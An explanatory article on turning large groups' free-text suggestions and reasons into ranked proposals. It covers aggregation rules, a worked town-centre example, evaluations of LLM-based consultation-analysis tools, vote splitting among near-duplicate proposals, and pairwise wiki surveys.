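# Combining open-ended suggestions and reasons from large groups into a ranked view

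## What it means to rank a group's open-ended suggestions

Ranking a group's open-ended suggestions means turning many people's answers to an open question into an ordered list of proposals that represents the group's view. City governments do this when they consult residents, and companies and online communities do it when they ask their members what to change. Unlike voters choosing from a list of candidates, participants write the options themselves, often in overlapping words, and many also explain their reasons. The organiser then has to work out which messages make the same suggestion, how many people support it, and what to do with the explanations.

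*‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) proposes a common vocabulary for processes of this kind (CI stands for collective intelligence). In a collective response system, participants respond to a prompt in their own words, and each of them evaluates some of the other responses, for instance by agreeing or disagreeing. The system then combines those evaluations into a result that represents the whole group. In Ovadya's illustration, five thousand residents name their city's most important challenge in education, vote on one another's answers, and then see which have the most approval and which have the most support across political divides. Polis and Remesh already work this way. Taiwan has used Polis in making policy, and the United Nations has used Remesh to hear from people in a war-torn country.

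Ovadya largely leaves open what makes a response the "best" one. It could be the response with the most approvals, the most approvals across divides, or something else, and most of the hard choices are about how to define it. Ovadya also cautions that a single round collects gut opinions rather than considered judgments, and suggests further rounds in which participants explore their motivations.

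### Four inputs and the steps to a ranking

A ranking can draw on four kinds of input. A *proposal* is one distinct suggestion from the free text, after the organiser has merged duplicates. *Support* is the number of people who back a proposal, so someone who posts the same idea five times counts once. A *reason* is a consideration someone gives for or against a proposal. *Conviction* is how strongly a person says they favour or oppose it. A plain agree-or-disagree vote records support but not reasons or conviction.

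The organiser first sorts the messages into distinct proposals and distinct reasons, then works out who supports what. The data on support are usually incomplete, since nobody in a large group reads every proposal. An *aggregation rule* turns these data into a ranking. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines such a rule as a function that assigns a collective judgment to each admissible combination of individual judgments, so an organiser who publishes the rule before the votes come in cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. Some rules also use how strongly people hold their views, or the reasons themselves.

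Open-ended suggestions are hard to fit into the standard theory of aggregation. Endriss (2020), in *Collective Information*, describes aggregation as combining many people's pieces of information into one piece of the same type. For example, each member of a hiring committee ranks the candidates, and these rankings are combined into one. In an open consultation, people submit sentences, and someone has to construct a list of options from them before anything can be ranked. Two organisers who group the same messages differently will apply the same rule to different ballots, and they can end up with different rankings even though no participant has changed their mind.

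### A town centre with four proposals

Suppose a town asks 100 residents how to improve its centre, and the sorting leaves four proposals: a car-free high street (C), night buses (N), repaired pavements (R) and cheaper parking (P). The residents belong to two groups that usually disagree on local matters, X with 60 people and Y with 40, and each resident approves two proposals. An *approval matrix* has one row per person and one column per proposal. Merging the identical rows makes it short enough to print:

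| Residents | C | N | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in X | 30 | 30 | | |
| 24 in X | 24 | | 24 | |
| 6 in X | | 6 | 6 | |
| 24 in Y | | 24 | | 24 |
| 8 in Y | | | 8 | 8 |
| 8 in Y | 8 | | 8 | |
| Total | 62 | 60 | 46 | 32 |

If the town counts approvals, the car-free street comes first, night buses a close second, pavements third and parking last. Whether this is the right ranking depends on what the town wants to use it for.

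### Tracking a fact, summarising preferences, finding common ground

Sometimes the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the votes. Dietrich and List give the example of about 800 fairgoers guessing the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The town's question would be similar if it asked which proposal would bring the most visitors to the centre next year. Nobody knows the answer yet, but each vote is a fallible estimate of it.

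Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, examine which voting rules can be justified as ways of estimating a correct outcome. They assume that each vote is a noisy perception of that outcome, and that the errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every voter. The best rule then picks the outcome that would make the observed votes most probable. Rules that give points for each position on a ballot can be justified this way under a suitable pattern of errors. No pattern of errors justifies the Bucklin rule, which ranks candidates by how far down the ballots one must go before a majority includes them.

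Crowds are accurate under strict conditions. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem covers a choice between two options. If all voters are equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and are right or wrong independently of each other, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List extend the result to medians and to several linked questions, but call their assumptions very unrealistic. Independence is a particular problem in consultations where people read each other's arguments. List (2017) points out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that discussion may make each voter more reliable while making their errors less independent.

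Often there is no hidden answer and the town just wants to know what people want. Conitzer and Sandholm describe voting in this case as a search for a compromise that maximises the group's combined welfare. List explains that majority rule between two options maximises combined welfare if everyone gains one unit from getting their way and nothing otherwise. This assumes equal stakes. If a shift worker needs night buses to keep a job, while someone voting for the car-free street would merely find it pleasant, counting votes no longer measures welfare, and how strongly people care starts to matter. With more than two options, List concludes that no rule is best everywhere, because every rule gives up some property that people would reasonably want.

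A town might instead look for a proposal that both groups can accept. Night buses have 60% approval in both groups, while the car-free street has 90% in X and 20% in Y. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that majoritarian voting rules may be unsuited to this aim because they override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They turn to the proportional veto core, a concept from the economist Hervé Moulin. It lets a coalition block an option if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other options. A coalition with 30% of the voters needs to prefer more than 70% of the options, and a smaller coalition needs to prefer a larger share.

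Approvals are not full rankings, so applying this to the town takes one more assumption. Suppose the 32 people in Y who do not approve the car-free street all rank it last. They are 32% of the town, so they can block any option that they all rank below more than 68% of the options. They rank the car-free street below three of the four options, or 75%, so they can block it despite its 62 approvals. If everyone in X ranks cheaper parking last, they can block that too. No coalition is both large enough and united enough to block night buses.

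Organisers do not always state their aim, and one set of votes can serve more than one. *Bridging Systems* (2023) gives the example of YourView, a not-for-profit platform that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election. YourView published two figures for each policy proposal, the raw percentage in favour and a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most weight to the participants with the highest credibility scores. The raw percentage suits a summary of preferences. Credibility weighting makes more sense if some people are better judges than others, which assumes that judgments about a proposal can be right or wrong.

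The aims also mix within a single vote. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money. The model in *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) treats the quality of projects as a fact that all voters value alike, and its proposed extension gives voters different preferences that depend on the facts. For example, a resident might vote for night buses because they want to get home safely, which is a preference, and believe that buses will help, which may be false.

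### Agreeing on a proposal without agreeing why

Of the 60 people who approve night buses, the 36 in X want a safe way home in the evening and the 24 in Y want to reach late shifts. The group has *convergence* on night buses, meaning that many people back the same proposal, but it has no shared reason for backing it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of roughly this type "incompletely theorized." In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) and *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that judges who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle cases by agreeing on the result and a narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper theory. In ordinary politics, too, people may all want to protect endangered species, some because they feel an obligation to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant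 might yield a medicine. Sunstein regards such agreements mostly as a strength because they let people with little time and incompatible convictions reach decisions and treat one another with respect.

That defence seems right as far as it goes, since a town shouldn't have to debate what makes a good life before it buys a bus. But new facts could weaken some of Sunstein's three reasons for protecting species more easily than others. A sense of obligation to nature would survive almost any discovery, while the hope of medicines depends on what the plants contain. The reasons for night buses also depend on facts.

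Suppose the town now learns that most evening attacks happen at bus stops and that the buses would make the journey home no safer, and the 36 people in X withdraw their approval. Support for night buses, which was equal in both groups, disappears in X and falls from 60 to 24 overall. Cheaper parking now leads with 32, and the ranking becomes C, R, P, N. Nobody could have predicted this from the original totals, because night buses would also have had 60 supporters if all of them had wanted to reach late shifts.

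Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, also argue that people who differ in their values, beliefs and preferences can still share a *meta-consensus*. List describes a group that cannot agree on a ranking but does agree that the dispute is about how to trade off the economy against the environment. A ranked list alone would not show this kind of agreement either.

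### Four degrees of preserving reasons

Many procedures do not record participants' reasons. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes this problem in decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members typically govern by yes-or-no votes on proposals. When members reject a funding request, the tally does not show whether they disliked the idea, the plan, the budget or the timing. This leaves the proposer with little guidance for the next attempt and does little to help the losing side accept the result.

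One experiment offers encouraging but limited support for keeping reasons in view. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 online workers on topics such as the minimum wage. Some participants explored a display that placed people's predicted support for a policy beside experiences those people had described in interviews. All participants then encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust and more understanding of other people's views, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with those who disagreed. The support is limited because personal experiences are not quite the same as reasons, and the participants did not have to live with the decisions.

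*Preserving reasons* means keeping enough information to tell which reasons led people to support a proposal, how many people relied on each, and what would happen if one of them no longer held. The least demanding approach is to store the reasons beside the result, as YourView did by collecting comments for and against each proposal. Readers of those comments can see that someone mentioned safety on the way home, but not whether two people or 36 relied on it.

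*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Every vote must carry a tag from a fixed list of eight, such as "well-sourced", "redundant" or "harmful". The tags provide data for later analysis, and having to choose one discourages thoughtless approval. The ranking itself comes from the votes, weighted by each voter's reputation. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) instead use public endorsements of arguments, and the links between arguments, to choose which arguments each voter reads before voting. They do not let the software declare any argument accepted or defeated, because it would then be deciding which arguments voters should stop considering.

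The arguments for and against a proposal can also determine its result. The result may then contradict the majority's view of the proposal itself, as Dietrich and List illustrate with three experts. The experts consider three claims: that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, that passing it would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice, and that the ocean will be ice-free. One expert accepts all three. Another accepts the claim about gases but denies the link to ice loss, and the third accepts the link but doubts that gases will rise so far, so both reject the conclusion. Two of the three experts accept each premise, but two reject the conclusion that follows from them.

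Dietrich and List prove that when questions are linked in this way, no rule can meet six modest conditions at once, including treating participants equally, giving consistent results, and settling each question only by the judgments on that question. An organiser therefore has to choose whether to decide by the group's reasons or by its direct votes. Deciding by reasons may select a proposal that most people voted against.

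The most informative way to use reasons is to show how the result would change if one of them turned out to be wrong, and this can be done even if the reasons don't determine the ranking. The town can keep its simple count of approvals if it records the reason behind each one, then recount without the people who relied on the safety argument. Keeping that record reduces privacy because it links individuals to their views.

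The recount also assumes that all 36 would withdraw their approval, but some may have had a second reason or may just like buses. If nine of them still approve, night buses have 33 approvals and remain ahead of parking. Night buses need 23 of the 36 to stay in second place, ahead of the pavements, which have 46. The town can better estimate how many would still approve by asking people, when they vote, whether they would still want the proposal if their main reason turned out to be wrong.

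## Turning free text into distinct proposals and reasons

The town could recount support for night buses without the safety argument only because it knew which supporters relied on that argument. Residents give this information in free-text messages, so someone has to extract it. Errors in this step carry through to the final ranking, because a vote-counting rule counts duplicate proposals as separate options.

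### Asking the question

If the town only asks "What would improve the centre?", many residents will name a proposal without giving a reason, and no later step can recover the missing reasons. Asking for each suggestion and its reason in separate boxes helps, because residents then do part of the sorting themselves.

A follow-up question can draw more detail from a vague answer. *Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey tool in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads each answer and writes one follow-up question. When a student complained that some engineering courses were outdated, the tool asked which ones. The student named the courses on AI and language processing and suggested a topic on building chatbots. In two field studies with 93 students, participants reported giving more thoughtful answers than in ordinary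 surveys. This is encouraging, but it is only their own impression.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger randomised trial, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, to test whether reflection improves the discussion that follows. US participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities before a text chat in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked short, neutral questions to help them separate what they knew from what they assumed and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Each group of three then discussed public broadcasting funds, work requirements for public health insurance, or live facial recognition by police. In all, 1,173 people in 391 groups completed the study.

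An LLM scored every message on the Discourse Quality Index, which rates, among other things, how well speakers justify their views and how they treat counterarguments. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations above the control groups and 0.27 above the groups that had reflected in writing. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The evidence on justifications is weaker. The chatbot groups justified their views better than the written-reflection groups, but their lead over the control groups could be chance (p = 0.077), and both comparisons were exploratory. The overall gain came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 one-sided groups, scores were similar after all three activities.

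For a consultation, this suggests that a few questions from a chatbot may draw out better reasons than a longer form would. This evidence is indirect because the trial measured live chats, not written submissions. Reflection can also change people's views. During the seven minutes, 30% of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, against 17% of the control group, although total movement was about the same in every condition after the discussions. A town that uses such a chatbot should probably record people's approvals before and after they use it.

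### Splitting messages and labelling reasons

Suppose a resident writes, "Run buses after eleven so I'm not walking home in the dark, and don't make parking cheaper, the high street is jammed enough already." The message contains a proposal with a reason for it, and a reason against a different proposal. A tool that gives each message one label would lose half of the message. The survey tool of Lei and colleagues can place one answer under several themes, as can Consult, from the British government's Incubator for AI, and CAT, which the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute.

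The labels "for" and "against" only make sense relative to a proposal. "The high street is jammed" is a reason against cheaper parking and a reason for the car-free street. If the town pools all the reasons and sorts them separately from the proposals, it can't tell afterwards which proposal each one was about. It should therefore store each reason in its original words, along with its author, the proposal, and whether it is for or against.

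Sorting by topic alone can group people who disagree. The car-free street and cheaper parking are both about cars in the centre, so a theme called "cars in the centre" would contain 94 of the 100 residents: 62 who want fewer cars and 32 who want it to be cheaper to bring one. None of them approves both proposals. The systems that Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) compare in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* start from arguments that someone has already sorted by topic and side, so their scores don't show how often the sorting fails. It does fail sometimes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions responses whose sentiment CAT misread, and others where it inferred themes without enough evidence in the text.

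Splitting can also lose conditions. When someone backs the car-free street only if the buses run until late, splitting this into two approvals drops the "only if". The simplest fix is to keep the condition as a note on the approval, so the town can find these people if it decides against the late buses.

### Four ways to group by meaning

The traditional method is human coding. Researchers read a sample of responses, list recurring themes, refine the list, and apply it to the remaining responses. The Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses and says the whole job typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget. The method gives researchers a good grasp of context, but a sample can miss rare points. A point that 1% of people make has a 37% chance of being missed by a random sample of 100 responses, and a 13% chance with 200.

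Embedding and clustering takes less computation. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One system that Altemeyer and colleagues describe computes embeddings for all the arguments, compresses them, looks for dense groups, and asks a language model to summarise each group. Arguments in very small groups count as ungrouped, and the system can then add them to the most similar larger group. Rare points therefore either drop out or end up under a label that doesn't quite fit. In another system, the organiser sets how similar two groups must be before they merge. A high threshold leaves one proposal split across several groups, and a low one merges different proposals.

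Key point analysis produces a list of short points, each with a count of the arguments that match it. An early system selects short, well-written sentences from the participants' own text as candidate points, matches the remaining arguments to them, and ranks the candidates by number of matches. It then deletes any candidate too similar to one ranked above it. Participants can recognise their own language in the result, but the counts are of arguments, so an organiser still has to work out how many people they represent.

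Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, examined a standard dataset for this task, in which people had written the key points and matched arguments to them. New annotators found that only 68% of the matched arguments in its three test topics expressed the reasoning of their key point, compared with 86% for key points that an LLM had generated without special tuning. Nearly half of the human-written key points were redundant, against about 5% of the LLM's. The sample is small, and only one annotator per topic judged the matches. Still, the result undermines the usual way of testing these systems, which scores them by how closely they match the human key points, even when those are worse than the system's own.

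The newest approach uses LLMs for most of the analysis. Consult drafts a list of themes from all the responses, officials revise the list, and an LLM then assigns each response to one or more themes. The open-source package ThemeFinder contains the code for both the drafting and the assigning. CAT runs an LLM over the same responses several times in different random orders and merges the resulting themes. Officials revise these themes while reading a random sample of responses, and several LLMs then vote on whether a theme applies to a response. CAT also extracts "golden insights", points that matter for policy even if only a few people made them. The department tried combining LLMs with older techniques such as clustering, and found that using LLMs alone worked as well or better.

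Lei and colleagues' tool sorts each answer as it arrives, adding it to an existing theme if one fits. The random order therefore matters, because the first few respondents can shape the categories for everyone after them.

### How well the tools match people

The British evaluations mostly use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer finds two themes in a response and the tool finds only one of them, the score for that response is 0.67.

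In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked its labels and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. The Department for Transport ran blind tests, in which people and CAT analysed the same responses separately, and live tests, in which researchers corrected CAT's labels.

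| Test | Did people see the tool's labels first? | F1, tool and people | F1, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures (Makinson and colleagues) | Yes | 0.76 | |
| Consult, disability benefits (Incubator for AI) | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, blind (Department for Transport) | No | 0.75 | |
| CAT, live (Department for Transport) | Yes | 0.93 | |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other. This comparison favours Consult because every reviewer started from Consult's labels and edited them. Two reviewers' labels can differ because of either person's edits, while Consult's labels differ from a reviewer's only where that reviewer made edits. Even careful reviewers would therefore usually seem to disagree more with each other than with Consult.

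CAT's blind score of 0.75 is a better guide, and still decent. On the questions where the department could compare, CAT generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But agreement between people can be fairly low. In the disability test, two reviewers gave identical labels to only 65% of responses, even though both had the same starting point. Results also vary a lot with the material. On responses that came in through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with a single reviewer, the score was 0.86, a jump so large that it is hard to interpret.

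Drafting the list of themes is harder than applying it. In the blind tests, CAT found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had found, with the share ranging from 57% to 85% across questions. Half of CAT's themes matched none on the human list. Some were probably real points that the coders had missed or thought too minor, and others may have been invented, but the test can't distinguish the two.

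The two tools also make different mistakes when they apply themes. CAT tended to add labels that the human coders hadn't chosen, while Consult more often left labels out. Reviewers in the disability test added 19,047 labels to Consult's output and removed 6,498. If each label is counted as an approval, CAT's extra labels add support that nobody expressed, and Consult's omissions leave out support that people did express.

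Whether such errors matter depends on how close the result is. Makinson and colleagues report that corrections had little effect on the ranking of themes, since no theme moved by more than one place on the question they use as an illustration. But the top two themes did swap places. Consult had counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, and after the reviewers' corrections the second led by 329 to 250. A policy team that wants to know the main concerns may not mind. The swap would matter more to the town, where the car-free street leads night buses by 62 to 60 and wrongly crediting two residents with wanting night buses would be enough for a tie.

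The tools do not reliably warn of this. The Department for Transport had hoped to use the model's probabilities to flag doubtful labels, but they were close to 100% for every label, including the wrong ones. The department instead gives CAT's users a confidence interval for each theme, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses. The interval shows how much the theme's count might change with a different set of respondents, but it leaves out labelling errors, so the true uncertainty is larger.

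### One proposal in two pieces, two proposals in one

Suppose the sorting fails to merge two wordings of the car-free street proposal, "close the high street to cars" and "pedestrianise the high street", and each of its 62 supporters approves only the wording they saw. If they divide evenly, each wording gets 31 approvals. Night buses now lead with 60, followed by the pavements with 46 and cheaper parking with 32. The car-free street has the most supporters but comes last because its approvals are split.

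The opposite error is merging distinct proposals, which can overstate support. Night buses and repaired pavements both help people who don't drive, so a tool might merge them into "getting around without a car". All 100 residents approve at least one of the two, so the merged proposal would appear to have unanimous support, even though only six people want both.

When it is unclear whether two wordings make the same proposal, it makes sense to keep them separate, provided that someone looks for duplicates before the count. If the town has recorded approvals for each wording, it can merge them later by counting everyone who approved either, but if it has recorded only the merged theme, it would have to go back to the original messages to separate them.

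Voting theorists call near-identical options *clones*. Strictly, a set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing one never changes whether the winner comes from that set. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) shows how easily a rule can fail this test. When everyone votes only for their favourite, a candidate with 62 votes beats a rival with 38. If a clone of the winner is added, the 62 votes may split into 28 and 34, and the rival wins. Under the Borda count, which gives points for each position on a ballot, clones can instead help a candidate. If at least one voter prefers the losing candidate, adding enough clones of that candidate makes it win.

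Counting approvals does better, since people can approve both versions. If all 62 supporters of the car-free street had seen and approved both wordings, each wording would have 62 approvals, and the only problem would be a duplicate at the top of the town's list. But in an open consultation, most people never see most of the proposals, so counting approvals can still split the vote.

Real duplicates are rarely exact either. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) studies options that are almost clones, for instance because a small share of voters would rank something else between them. It proves that for any voting rule that matches majority voting when there are only two options, deleting an approximate clone can change the outcome, however close the pair is to being exact clones.

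For example, suppose 49 voters prefer both wordings of the car-free street to night buses, and 49 prefer night buses to both. The last two voters rank the first wording top, then night buses, then the second wording. If the town deletes the second wording, the first beats night buses by 51 to 49. If it deletes the first wording, night buses win by 51 to 49. No result for the original three options can agree with both, so in a close contest the choice of which "duplicate" to delete may decide the winner. An organiser should make that choice before seeing the votes, or at least publish it.

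Reasons can be split or merged in the same way, and duplicates are even harder to identify. In the dataset that Shi and Cocarascu examined, one topic was whether childhood vaccinations should be mandatory. An annotator decided that "child vaccination saves lives" covered three points: vaccinations are effective, they protect others, and they stop disease from spreading. This works for a short summary, but not for an organiser who wants to know what happens if a reason fails. If a vaccine turned out to protect the child without stopping the disease from spreading, "it protects others" would no longer hold, while "it is effective" would. A better test for merging two reasons is whether the same discovery would undermine both. By that test, "a safe way home" and "getting to late shifts" should stay separate, even though both are about night buses.

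LLMs can also split text into too many pieces. Experts who reviewed LLM-written themes for *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) thought them strong overall but sometimes fragmented, and suggested merging some that overlapped.

### Which points disappear

Governments now collect more comments than any official could read, so some compression is unavoidable. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that compression is never neutral because it determines what institutions learn. She proposes five standards for AI-assisted listening: being faithful to what people said, preserving disagreement, letting readers trace a summary back to its evidence, letting the people it represents contest it, and connecting what government hears to decisions.

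In the Scottish consultation, reviewers marked 14% of responses as "Other", often because a response made a point that was not on the list of themes. When they looked back, they felt that most of these points had been in Consult's first, longer list, before the software and the officials shortened it. They also split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic. How finely to divide the themes depended on the decisions the officials had to make.

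Rare points are the most likely to go missing. *In your own words* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 free-text answers on each aspect of identity in a survey, looking for ideas that the computed themes had missed. Most of the missed ideas appeared in 1% to 10% of answers, which is unsurprising because the method could learn only 32 themes. The ranking check on Consult's disability test would not catch the loss of such rare points, because it left out any theme that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, which could mean a point made by 249 people on a question with 5,000 responses.

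Some losses have little to do with the length of the list. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared the interview excerpts chosen by human coders with those chosen by two versions of GPT-4o. Of the excerpts the humans chose, 44% were picked by neither version. Human coders also miss things, so this doesn't prove that the model was wrong each time, but the humans and the model would have built their themes from different evidence.

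*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most direct test of whether AI represents minority views less well, although it concerns written summaries, not theme labels. For each of two questions, 1,000 Americans gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Summaries by 18 LLMs represented the opinions that people thought were in the minority less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores. The gap almost vanished when the researchers picked opinions at random instead, so group size alone doesn't explain it.

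They also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and these also scored below average. Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority were also in the other. Those who felt like outsiders often expressed fairly common views hesitantly, while those with unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual. A town that protects only rare content would therefore still miss some of the people who feel ignored. However, a specially trained model did the scoring, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48.

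Summaries can also misrepresent how common each point was. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US federal rules, found that LLMs spread their claims almost evenly over a rule's provisions, whereas people concentrated on a few. The models also agreed most with government and industry. If an organiser asks an LLM for the main points without checking how many people made each one, a minor complaint may look as important as the issue most people wrote about.

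*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* draws the natural conclusion.

This 2026 position paper argues that any synthesis should preserve minority perspectives and match the real distribution of preferences. It says this is hard because minority views are often scarce in both the models' training data and their summaries.

### Letting authors correct the result

People know best what their own messages meant, but in the British tests, officials, researchers and crowdworkers judged the labels, and no one asked the people who wrote the messages. LLMs are a poor substitute for asking them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected opinions from 4,500 people, who also rated how well a summary represented their own opinion, among other qualities. When ordinary LLMs gave the ratings instead, their correlation with the people's ratings never exceeded 0.4.

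After the sorting, the town could show each resident the proposals and reasons recorded under their name, including whether each reason is for or against, and let them confirm, move, split or add to them. It should hide the totals until the corrections are in, or some people may move their message to whichever proposal is winning. It should also keep the original labels so that it can count the changes. If 40 residents reply and eight of them change something, the town has a rough estimate of how often the sorting goes wrong, at least for the kind of person who replies. A consultation with 100,000 responses could do the same with a random sample.

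The same screen can help find duplicates. The town could show supporters of "close the high street to cars" the other wording and ask whether they would approve that too. If nearly all of them say yes, it can merge the two with some confidence. If many say no, perhaps because they think one version would also ban delivery vans, the town should keep them as separate proposals.

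## Counting support when nobody can judge every proposal

With four proposals and 100 residents, the town can ask everyone about every proposal, so its approval matrix has no gaps. Open consultations soon grow too large for this. In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office invited residents to suggest and compare ideas for a greener city. The consultation ended with 269 ideas and about 1,400 participants, which would give a matrix of some 375,000 cells. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) found about 90% of the cells empty, because most participants never saw most of the ideas.

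The column totals of such a table can't be compared directly, because a proposal with 40 approvals may have had 50 readers or 500. The organiser has to decide what to ask people about the few proposals they see and how to estimate what they would have thought of the rest.

### Approving, rating, ranking and comparing

The simplest question is whether someone approves of a proposal. The results are easy to explain and are direct counts of people. But a resident who likes every proposal can approve them all, and then the town can't learn that resident's priorities.

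Star ratings carry more information in principle, but people use the stars inconsistently. In 2013 Finland's Ministry of the Environment asked the public to help revise its law on off-road traffic, which mostly concerns snowmobiles and all-terrain vehicles, and 308 people evaluated the resulting ideas. Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) found in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* that participants who had just given one star gave the next idea one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After a five-star rating, the figures were 22% and 39%. They interpret this as bias from the previous rating, though some of the pattern probably arises because some people rate more harshly than others. Either way, three stars from one person don't mean the same as three stars from another.

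Ranking a handful of proposals avoids this problem and is fairly quick. In the full version of the Finnish study, *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2015), Lee, Goel and colleagues fitted a line to the time people took, which gives about 17 seconds for two proposals and 61 seconds for six. A ranking of six contains 15 pairwise comparisons, which would take more than four minutes one pair at a time. However, 15 comparisons from one person give less information about the group than 15 from different people.

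The smallest possible ranking compares two proposals. Salganik and Levy argue that these comparisons are hard to manipulate because the software chooses the pairs, so a campaigner can't go straight to a favourite idea. One participant in an earlier survey got round this by clicking "I can't decide" until their preferred idea appeared, then voting for it. Salganik and Levy's website now ignores any vote cast directly after an "I can't decide" response.

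A comparison doesn't show whether the person wants either proposal. If the pair is the car-free street and the pavements, the 24 residents in Y who approve only night buses and cheaper parking still have to pick one, and their choice counts as a win for a proposal they don't support.

### Who sees which proposal

Suppose the town runs its consultation on a website that lists the most approved proposals first. Night buses happen to get the first few approvals and move to the top, so 80 residents see them and only 50 see the car-free street. Night buses collect 48 approvals (60%) and the car-free street 31 (62%). If both sets of readers are typical, more residents favour the car-free street. But night buses stay at the top because they have more approvals, which helps them keep their lead.

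Dividing approvals by the number of readers corrects this case, giving 60% and 62%, but it doesn't help when a proposal's readers differ from everyone else. If 45 of the 50 people who saw the car-free street belonged to X, where 90% approve it, its approval rate would be about 83%.

Random assignment deals with both problems. If software picks at random which proposals each resident judges, a proposal's approval rate is a fair estimate of its rate in the whole town, apart from chance error. But with 50 random readers, the estimate for the car-free street would usually fall within about ten percentage points of the true 62%, which is far too imprecise to tell it apart from night buses at 60%.

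Late suggestions have had less time to collect votes, so they need to be shown more often. Salganik and Levy's website, All Our Ideas, shows people two ideas at a time and uses a "catch-up" rule to choose the pair. A pair's chance of being shown is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of votes on it so far, so a pair with no votes is ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. A cap stops any single pair from appearing too often.

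If the organiser only wants a winner, Lee and colleagues suggest that the software quickly drop ideas that are clearly losing and use the remaining votes on the contenders. This saves effort but leaves support for lower-ranked ideas poorly measured, which matters if a small group badly needs one of them.

None of this corrects for differences in how much people participate. Salganik and Levy imagine a survey in which all vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. Vegans would then cast most of the votes on a new idea for bike racks, and the estimated support among people who never saw the idea would be too high.

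### How a pairwise wiki survey works

In a pairwise wiki survey, the organiser asks one question and supplies a few starting ideas. The software shows each participant two ideas at a time and asks which is better, for as long as the participant wants to continue. Participants can add their own ideas, which join the pool once the organiser approves them. The results are on a separate page, so people don't see how an idea is doing just before they vote on it.

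Turning the choices into a ranking takes a statistical model. The best known is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every idea a positive number called its strength. If idea A has strength *a* and idea B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose 20 residents compare the car-free street with night buses, and 12 choose the car-free street. Another 30 compare night buses with the pavements, and 20 choose night buses. Strengths of 3 for the car-free street, 2 for night buses and 1 for the pavements fit both results exactly, since 3/(3+2) = 12/20 and 2/(2+1) = 20/30. They also predict that the car-free street would beat the pavements 75% of the time, although nobody has compared those two.

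| | Against C | Against N | Against R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-free street (C) | | 60% | 75% | 67.5 |
| Night buses (N) | 40% | | 67% | 53 |
| Pavements (R) | 25% | 33% | | 29 |

The score is an idea's chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. An idea with a score of 50 is as likely to win as to lose. The score therefore depends on which other ideas are in the pool, and a high score doesn't mean most people want the idea.

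Salganik and Levy use a closely related model that replaces the formula above with one based on the normal curve, which gives nearly the same results in practice. The model estimates a separate value of each idea for each participant. These values depend mainly on the participant's own votes if they voted often, but mostly on other people's votes if they voted only twice.

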